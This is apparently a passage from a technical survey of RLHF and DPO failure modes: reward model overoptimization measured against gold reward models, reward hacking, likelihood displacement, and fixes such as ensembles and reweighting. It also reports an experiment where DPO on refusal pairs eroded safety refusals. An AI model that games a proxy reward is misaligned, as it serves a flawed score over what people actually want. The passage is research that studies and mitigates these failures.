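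These violations need not be cycles. The earlier example with 100 annotators breaks strong transitivity even though A beats both B and C. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the Bradley-Terry model than it is for cyclic preferences.

Chawla and colleagues interpret the mixture as a sign that a model holds several sets of values, as a group of people does, but their results on factual tasks make this less convincing. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations took the equivalent of almost five rankings, although only one ranking is correct. Its choices in the moral dilemmas took only about 2.4. Some of the extra rankings may come from the model using different mistaken rules of thumb. Collecting more verdicts from the same model would not remove these errors, because they recur whenever it uses the same rule.

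## Experiments with a known true reward: how reward models go out of date

RLHF can end at the wrong policy even if people's preferences contain no cycles. The reward model only approximates what people want, and training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. To observe this, experimenters need to know the true reward of every answer the policy gives. Measuring it with people would take a very large number of judgements, so experimenters treat the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward.

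### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design that most later experiments follow. The experimenters use one reward model, the gold model, as the true reward. It picks the better answer in each pair, and they train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on its choices. They then train the policy against the proxy alone, but also score the policy's answers with the gold model at every stage so that they can compare the two models' scores.

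Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team kept a tenth of them for testing. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters. The team trained them with PPO and, in nearly all runs, used no KL penalty.

This design can't test whether the gold model's standard is the right one. Gao and colleagues point out that labelers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, a problem the experiment leaves out. They also note that reward models are similar to one another, so results for a proxy that imitates a gold model may not hold for one that imitates people.

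The gold model also gives every answer a single score, and in the original experiment it always preferred the answer with the higher score, so its labels contained no cycles or disagreement between annotators. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. The original results are therefore more likely to understate the problems with human labels than to exaggerate them.

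### How the true reward rises and falls

As training proceeds, the gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found that the following curve fits the gold score well in reinforcement learning:

true reward = d · (a − b log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, and the starting policy's reward is set to zero. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Roughly, a sets how fast the policy improves at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

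For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 = 1.5, at a KL divergence of e³, or about 20. It returns to zero where log d = a/b = 2.5, at a KL divergence of about 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

| KL divergence | True reward, b = 0.4 | True reward, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 2.92 |
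| 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 |
| 148 | 0.00 | 3.05 |
| 200 | −0.84 | 2.90 |

Larger proxies had about the same a but a smaller b. As the last column shows, a modest fall in b moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106 and raises the best true reward from 1.79 to 3.09. The proxy's own score grows roughly in proportion to d throughout, so the reward curve that a developer normally sees doesn't show where the true reward peaks.

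More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, whereas going over the same data four times instead of once didn't improve it. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion one because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

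Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy then have an expected true reward 1 point above average, so the true reward still rises with the proxy's score. For the true reward to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained only on data in which longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

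### How far a given amount of data can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in true reward is no more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

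where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain stops growing when either the KL budget or the data run out. If p is 0.01 and K is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 4.2. Five hundred times as much data doesn't even double the limit.

The formula suggests letting K grow in line with log(pM), which is about 8 in the second case. That number isn't suitable for PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for the same gain than best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The proof also assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a judgement of one answer gives no information about similar ones, whereas a real reward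 model depends on generalising between similar answers.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained only 57%. The returns to data therefore diminish steeply, but the two logarithmic fits are too close to tell which curve is right for this proxy. For the two larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels had no noise.

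For this test, they selected or reweighted answers from one fixed model rather than training policies. Their theory also explains the levelling-off better than the fall. In their construction, the reward model scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, so optimising harder can't lower the expected true reward. Real proxies lack this property, which is why their gold scores can decline.

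### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss), each at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

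For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. With a weak KL penalty, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The results therefore support the rise and fall in win rates more strongly than the exact formula.

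IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO, which fits the argument that its loss keeps the KL penalty effective when everyone agrees about a pair. Larger models also declined less. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated at all. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes. That is true of its shape, but the description leaves out these differences in severity.

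Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly predicted the win rate, so a developer couldn't have found the best checkpoint from the usual training statistics. The win rate still rose and then fell after correcting for answer length. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the weakness that Song and colleagues proved for DPO, whose loss doesn't constrain answers that nobody compared. But the experiment had no gold model. People labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 judged the summaries, so part of the decline could reflect differences between GPT-4's judgments and the labellers'.

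### Why the best fit stops being the best

In ordinary RLHF, collecting more labels of the same kind may not be enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why by following the training process with unlimited data.

1. The first policy writes pairs of answers and people compare them. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the reward model with the lowest possible loss on answers from that policy.
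2. The policy changes after the first update, and so does the mix of answers that the reward model has to score.
3. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the same scores are best for every mix and nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has to accept errors somewhere, and the original fit put them where the first policy rarely went. A different set of scores would generally fit the new mix better.
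4. Later policy updates still use the old scores. They therefore follow the wrong gradient in general, and training can miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training steps.

As a simple example of the third step, suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length, with a true reward of −((length − 200)/100)², which is highest at 200 words. The reward model can only represent straight lines. If the first policy writes answers of around 100 words, the best-fitting line rises by about 0.02 per word. That line scores a 300-word answer 4 points above a 100-word one, although the two are equally good, and it scores a 400-word answer higher still. If the line were refitted to answers of around 300 words, it would fall by about 0.02 per word. Adding more 100-word answers would not correct the straight-line model's error, however many were added. A reward model that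 could represent the curve would learn it from either set of answers.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage. For rewards between 0 and 1, the reward model misjudges a policy's average reward by at most

C · ε,

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its own training answers. The coverage coefficient C measures how far the policy has moved away from them. If the prompts stay the same, C is the square root of the average of (π/π_ref)² over the training answers.

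Suppose 1% of the training answers are poems, and ε is 0.05. If the policy comes to write poems half the time, C is about 5 and the reward model could be wrong about the policy by up to 0.25. If the policy writes poems 99% of the time, C is about 9.9 and the bound rises to about 0.5. If only one in a million training answers were poems, C could reach 1,000, and the bound would be too large to guarantee anything.

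The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how large the error will be, and pairwise labels don't measure ε directly. But the formula shows two ways to reduce the risk. Collecting more labels of the old kind can lower ε, and labeling answers closer to those of the current policy lowers C. Tang and colleagues do not work out how to divide a budget between the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same difficulty as a problem of adaptivity, because the estimated reward changes the distribution on which it needs to be accurate.

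### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels for every update would be slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

(π(w) · π(l)) / (π_1(w) · π_1(l)),

where π is the current policy, π_1 is the first one, and w and l are the preferred and rejected answers. If the current policy is three times as likely as the first to give one answer and half as likely to give the other, the pair counts 1.5 times. They prove that if the weights stay below some limit, the reweighted reward model approaches the best fit for the current policy as the data grow. In a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a very small reward model, retraining the reward model this way let the policy get close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled.

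In the language-model tests, the reward model was retrained after every 100,000 samples. The gold standard was an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The next table gives win rates against the reference answers, as judged by the gold model.

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
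| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

These gains are large, but the weights probably did not produce most of them. Exact weights vary enormously for whole answers, so the team raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a million times as likely to produce as the first policy then counts only 1.4% more than a pair that both policies are equally likely to produce. The reward model therefore trains on nearly the original data.

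The method also resets the reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the reset reference and the old reward model won 67.5%, and the full three-stage method won 71.7%. Resetting the reference therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did. Isolating the effect of the weights would also require a comparison with a reward model retrained at each stage without them.

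Ackermann and colleagues state that their correction removes one cause of failure but does not guarantee that RLHF converges to an optimal policy. Reweighting can't supply information about answers that are missing from a finite dataset. Even a perfect refit at each stage isn't enough if the policy moves too far between refits. In the example with straight lines, if the policy lengthens its answers by 200 words before the refit, they go from 100 words to 300. Training on the new line then brings them back to 100, and the length can keep alternating without settling at 200.

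### New comparisons in every round

The direct remedy is to collect fresh comparisons from the latest policy and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a and b unchanged and distances adding up across rounds, the final true reward is b · d · log k higher than after a single round. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, one round that reaches a KL divergence of 148 would produce no gain in true reward, but four rounds covering the same total distance would raise it by 6.8.

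Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds directly and found a more modest benefit. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and human preferences. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxies 70 or 160 million. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for almost every variant. In each round the gold model labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL penalty.

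Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below zero. When each round restarted from the base policy, the fourth round's score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. But the gains levelled off after three rounds for most variants, and some overoptimization remained in every variant. At high KL divergence, the distributions of proxy and gold scores still drifted apart in every round.

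Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Most of the benefit probably came from the number of comparisons rather than the variety of answers they covered. When Wolf and colleagues used a sample from all rounds that was no larger than a single round's data, it did only slightly better than the latest round alone.

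The starting policy also mattered. Restarting every round from the base policy was the most robust, although it discards the previous round's progress. Training that continued from the latest policy never recovered from overoptimizing in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement but did not catch up with restarting, and the worst runs did not recover.

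Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, got better results by continuing from the latest policy. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the state of the policy at the end of each round. Wolf and colleagues used tiny reward models and almost no KL penalty, so their first round took the policy well past its peak, and later rounds had to repair it. The prediction by Gao and colleagues doesn't cover this case well, because it assumes that every round starts with a sound policy and improves it as the first round did.

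### Stronger penalties and several reward models

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest defence against an outdated reward model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving far past the point where the gold score peaks, but it did not raise that peak, because the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

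Coste and colleagues instead trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the models' scores for each answer by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

Suppose four of the five models score a poor answer at 1 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 6, while all five score a better answer at 1.5. The poor answer then has the higher average, 2 compared with 1.5. Taking the lowest score instead gives 1 for the poor answer and 1.5 for the better one. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives 0 and 1.5. Both of these cautious rules rank the better answer higher.

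In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, with or without label noise, but averaging led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2), which noticeably lowered the final gold score. This is good evidence that an ensemble lets the policy move further from its starting point without overoptimization, at least within the 3,000 PPO steps tested.

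An ensemble can only expose mistakes on which its members differ. In the example with straight lines, five reward models fitted to short answers would have nearly the same slope, so all five would give a high score to a 400-word answer. The results from Wolf and colleagues suggest that the capacity of the reward models matters. When each had 70 million parameters, combining the models from different rounds gave little advantage over using the latest one. With 160 million, taking either the average or the lowest of their scores came close to the results of pooling all the data.

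### Updating the reward model without new labels

Some recent methods update the reward model during reinforcement learning without collecting more human judgements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) feeds the policy's hidden states, its internal representation of each answer, into the reward model and updates part of that model at every training step. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the policy's own answers to improve the reward model and the policy together.

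The first method, R2M, improved the results of reinforcement learning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5% with one standard algorithm and from 29.5% to 35.6% with another. In summarisation, the win rate rose from about 75% to 81%. The hidden states seem to matter, because updating only the reward model's final scoring layer raised the AlpacaEval score from 28.4% to just 31.0% and lowered the summarisation win rate to about 67%.

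Huang and colleagues also report that the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. Those pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on the trained policy's answers. The update takes the answers that the reward model already scores highest and lowest and trains the model to widen the gap between their scores. If the top answer scored highest because of a mistake by the reward model, the update reinforces that mistake, whereas a new human label could correct it.

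A reward model can stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and checked all 25,600 answers from each run against a key the judge had not seen. The judge's probabilities differed from the true success rate by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The gap between average reward and true accuracy stayed flat throughout training, and the reward never exceeded the accuracy. But these questions had definite right answers, which makes it easier for a judge to stay accurate on new kinds of answers than when quality is a matter of preference.

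## Experiments on direct preference optimization: when preferred answers become less likely

DPO has no separate reward model that could go out of date, but its loss can fall while the answers people preferred become less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) and that of the rejected answer by 6. The gap grows from 0 to 4, so at β = 0.1 the loss on the pair drops from 0.693 to 0.513. The loss would drop by the same amount if the preferred answer gained 2 nats and the rejected one lost 2, but in the first case the model gives the preferred answer only 14% as often as before.

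Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it. The displacement is benign if those other answers are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Even the correct solution can make a preferred answer less likely. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, answer B is better than A, but the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives B 26.8% of the time, down from 30%, because C is better than both. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises a stronger claim by Rafailov and co-workers, that DPO inevitably makes preferred answers less likely. Averaged over answers drawn from the reference policy, log(π/π_ref) equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. But this forces preferred answers to become less likely on average only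 if they are typical of the reference policy, for instance because supervised training used the same answers.

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues first tested prompts that each stated an opinion, to which the model replied with one word to show whether it agreed. They trained the model on the preferred words with supervised learning, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

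| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Notable gains among words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 99% → 77% | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

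When the preferred and dispreferred words were opposites, the notable gains in probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, which is harmless. When the two words had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning became more likely. The results were similar without the supervised stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

A simplified model shows how training can make a preferred answer less likely. A language model scores each next word by multiplying the model's hidden state by that word's vector. Suppose the hidden state and the vectors are single numbers, and the words' numbers are 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −1.5 for Never. At a hidden state of −1, the model answers Yes 5% of the time, No 36% and Never 59%. Training it to prefer No over Never raises the hidden state, because No has the higher number. At a hidden state of 1, No is more likely than Never, but No has fallen from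 36% to 11%, while Never has fallen to 7% and Yes has risen to 82%.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, and training can also adjust the words' vectors, so "No" can gain probability directly. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred word still loses more when its vector points in a similar direction to the rejected word's. Words whose vectors align with the difference between those two vectors gain the most.

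The same effect can undo safety training. The team had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model identified the refusals, which counted as the preferred answers. DPO on these pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on new prompts.

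For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose which one to prefer. Choosing at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices can't explain the drop. As with "No" and "Never", training the model to prefer one refusal over another made refusals in general less likely.

### Three explanations

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the hidden states over each answer to get one vector per answer, take the inner product of the two vectors, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's vector. A high score means that the model represents the answers similarly.

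To test the CHES score, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always caused more displacement, for all three models. Training on low-scoring pairs made the preferred answers more likely. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, nor did comparing only the final hidden states. However, the CHES score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer than the preferred one, so some of its predictive power may come from length.

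In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) instead emphasise rejected answers that the model was already unlikely to give. Pushing down one word's score raises every other word's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely word gains the most. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of 70%, a good alternative 29%, and a rejected word 1%. One gradient step of size 1 that only pushes down the rejected word changes these to 78%, 22% and 0.2%. The rejected word's probability could fall by at most one percentage point, so nearly all of the leading word's increase comes from the good alternative. If the rejected word had started at 30%, with the other two in the same ratio, the good alternative's probability would have risen slightly.

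Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with up to 1.8 billion. During DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected answers. To find where the probability went, they took the model's most likely next word at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these words rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

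Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reports a similar rise when the preceding text consists of random words. The most likely words need not form a sensible sentence. The thesis links the effect to the phrases that some models repeat endlessly after DPO.

A third explanation, by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, concerns the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If g_w and g_l are the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers, one small DPO step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

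preferred: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l, rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖².

If the squared gradient lengths are 4 for the preferred answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's by 4, so the gap between them widens. With the lengths swapped, both would rise. These formulas apply to any small enough step, regardless of why the gradients overlap, so they are compatible with both of the other explanations.

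Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer became more likely when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both continued with the word "sentiment". Its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. DPO lowers the loss by making the shared ending less likely after the wrong label, but this also makes it less likely after the right one.

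### Telling the explanations apart

One-word answers help separate the squeezing effect from the effect of similar representations. If both answers are single words after the same prompt and the hidden state stays fixed, DPO raises one word and lowers the other, and the side effects on all other words cancel out. The preferred word should then become more likely, as it did with GPT-2. It became less likely in all the one-word experiments by Razin and colleagues, which suggests that the cause was changes in the hidden state rather than squeezing.

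The difference between the two sets of one-word results is still unexplained. In the GPT-2 experiment, "Positive" was the right answer to some prompts and the wrong answer to others, while Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time. Neither experiment tests whether this is the reason.

The safety experiment also supports similarity as the main cause. Squeezing should be weaker on a model's own answers, because the model is fairly likely to give them. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why on-policy DPO often works better. But refusal rates fell after training on the models' own answers. When Razin and colleagues instead used human-labelled answers from a variety of other models, the preferred answers became more likely and refusal rates did not drop.

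Squeezing better explains Ren and Sutherland's long runs on fixed data, where the most likely words gained probability even in contexts unrelated to the preferred answer. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, saw a related effect when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on right and wrong answers to 11 × 12. The right answers became more likely and the wrong ones less likely, as intended, but the model's original top answer also became more likely, even though it was not in the training pairs.

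Ren's thesis describes a similar problem in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an on-policy reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and rewards the correct ones. Some correct answers hardly became more likely, and others became less likely. Reducing the influence of certain words in the incorrect answers substantially lessened the problem.

### Pairs that tuned models still rank wrongly

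Even when training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, the rejected answer may still be more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the tuned models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

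The table gives results on AlpacaFarm. The ideal is the median accuracy, over a range of β values, of a model that perfectly optimises the RLHF or DPO objective.

| Model | Measured | Ideal | Measured, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

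Preferred answers are usually longer, and longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, which helps explain the scores below 50%. Adjusted for length, the scores are only slightly better than chance. The ideal scores may be too high, because they are calculated as if the votes of a few raters were the true split of opinion.

Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrected wrong rankings. They used it to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

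They also calculate how low the loss on a pair must go before the model ranks the two answers correctly. If the reference policy gives the rejected answer a lead of c nats in log-probability, the loss must fall below log(1 + e^(−βc)). At β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.31 for a lead of 10 nats and 0.007 for a lead of 50. Long answers can easily differ by 50 nats, since 50 extra tokens at one nat each are enough.

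Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how good a model's own answers are. Early in the training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy rose with the win rate. Later it kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. This fits the overoptimization seen in other DPO experiments.

### Adding a likelihood term or removing similar pairs

The simplest fix is to add a term to the loss that rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. In the gradient example, this multiplies the preferred answer's gradient by some k greater than 1. The preferred answer then changes by 4k − 5 and the rejected one by 5k − 9, so the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely if k is between 1.25 and 1.8. If k is smaller, the preferred answer still becomes less likely, and if k is larger, the rejected answer becomes more likely too.

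When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts, all four methods with such a term made the preferred summaries more likely, while DPO made them less likely. In the safety experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals. However, the combined loss generally has a different optimum from RLHF, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

Filtering out similar pairs raised refusal rates more than the extra term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% gave comparable results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Getting these results therefore meant discarding at least 85% of the data. The experiment rewarded only refusals, so it doesn't show how filtering affects helpfulness.

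*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, uses the pairs' difficulty to schedule training. On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed two methods that add a likelihood term. This suggests that difficult pairs can still be useful, but the comparison measured general answer quality, not the safety failure that filtering fixed.

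Ren and Sutherland train on both the preferred and rejected answers before running DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to one with the usual supervised stage 47% of the time before DPO and 69% of the time after four passes of DPO. Claude 3 preferred it 60% of the time after four passes. Both fine-tuned models still sometimes produced repetitive nonsense. Ren warns in his thesis that the method can be risky if the rejected answers contain harmful material, because DPO may not fully undo what the model learned from them.

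### DPO-Shift and the bilevel method

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a number f between 0 and 1. For one small step, this changes the balance between the gradients in the same way as k = 1/f, so f should be between about 0.56 and 0.8 in the example.

They prove that one step makes the preferred answer more likely than a DPO step would whenever the two gradients have a positive inner product. For Llama 3 8B, this was true of 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. But on 81.7% of the pairs, the change would also reduce the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. A value of f close to 1 limits this reduction, but it also limits how much more likely the preferred answer becomes.

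DPO-Shift did better than DPO in the team's win-rate tests with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. However, with f below 1, the term log Z no longer cancels when one substitutes the policy for the reward, so the proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum doesn't apply to DPO-Shift.

Stable preference optimization (SPO), the bilevel method of Jian and colleagues, combines supervised training and DPO in one problem. At each step, an inner loop of supervised training estimates how well the model could imitate the preferred answers. The outer step applies a modified DPO loss and penalises the model for falling short of that estimate. In practice, supervised training updates the model's main weights, while preference training updates a small set of added weights.

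The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original instruction-tuned model | 36.3% | 5.1% |
| Supervised | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| Supervised, then SPO | 49.3% | 54.4% |

DPO eliminated the Qwen model's gain from supervised training, while SPO increased that gain. But SPO also keeps training on correct solutions, so these results don't separate the benefit of the bilevel design from that of more supervised training. SPO's inner loop also adds computation to every step, and SPO has more settings to tune.

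### Replacing the KL penalty

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) attribute displacement, in which preferred answers become less likely, to the shape of the KL penalty. The penalty averages t log t over the reference policy's answers, where t is an answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. They prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all answers or only those in the training pairs.

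In the second case, the penalty on a pair is lowest when t log t reaches its minimum at t = 1/e, or about 37% of the answers' original probabilities. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimum of this restricted problem lowers the probabilities of both compared answers to 37% or less of their original values, and DPO's loss doesn't rule out that solution.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In the resulting loss, β effectively doubles for an answer whose probability has halved, so the pull back towards its original probability grows as the answer becomes less likely. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model.

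| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the deterioration, but after four passes the summaries were barely better than before preference training. It reduced displacement but didn't eliminate it. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so SquaredPO might do better with other settings. They prove that preventing displacement requires a penalty with its minimum at t = 1 or above, but not that such a penalty is sufficient.

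### Recent repairs and current models

Other work targets the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push on rejected answers once they become very unlikely, which can leave a smaller gap between preferred and rejected answers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to updates that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that counteracts this growth. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that displacement is concentrated in a few unusual tokens and adds a penalty that acts mainly on unlikely tokens.

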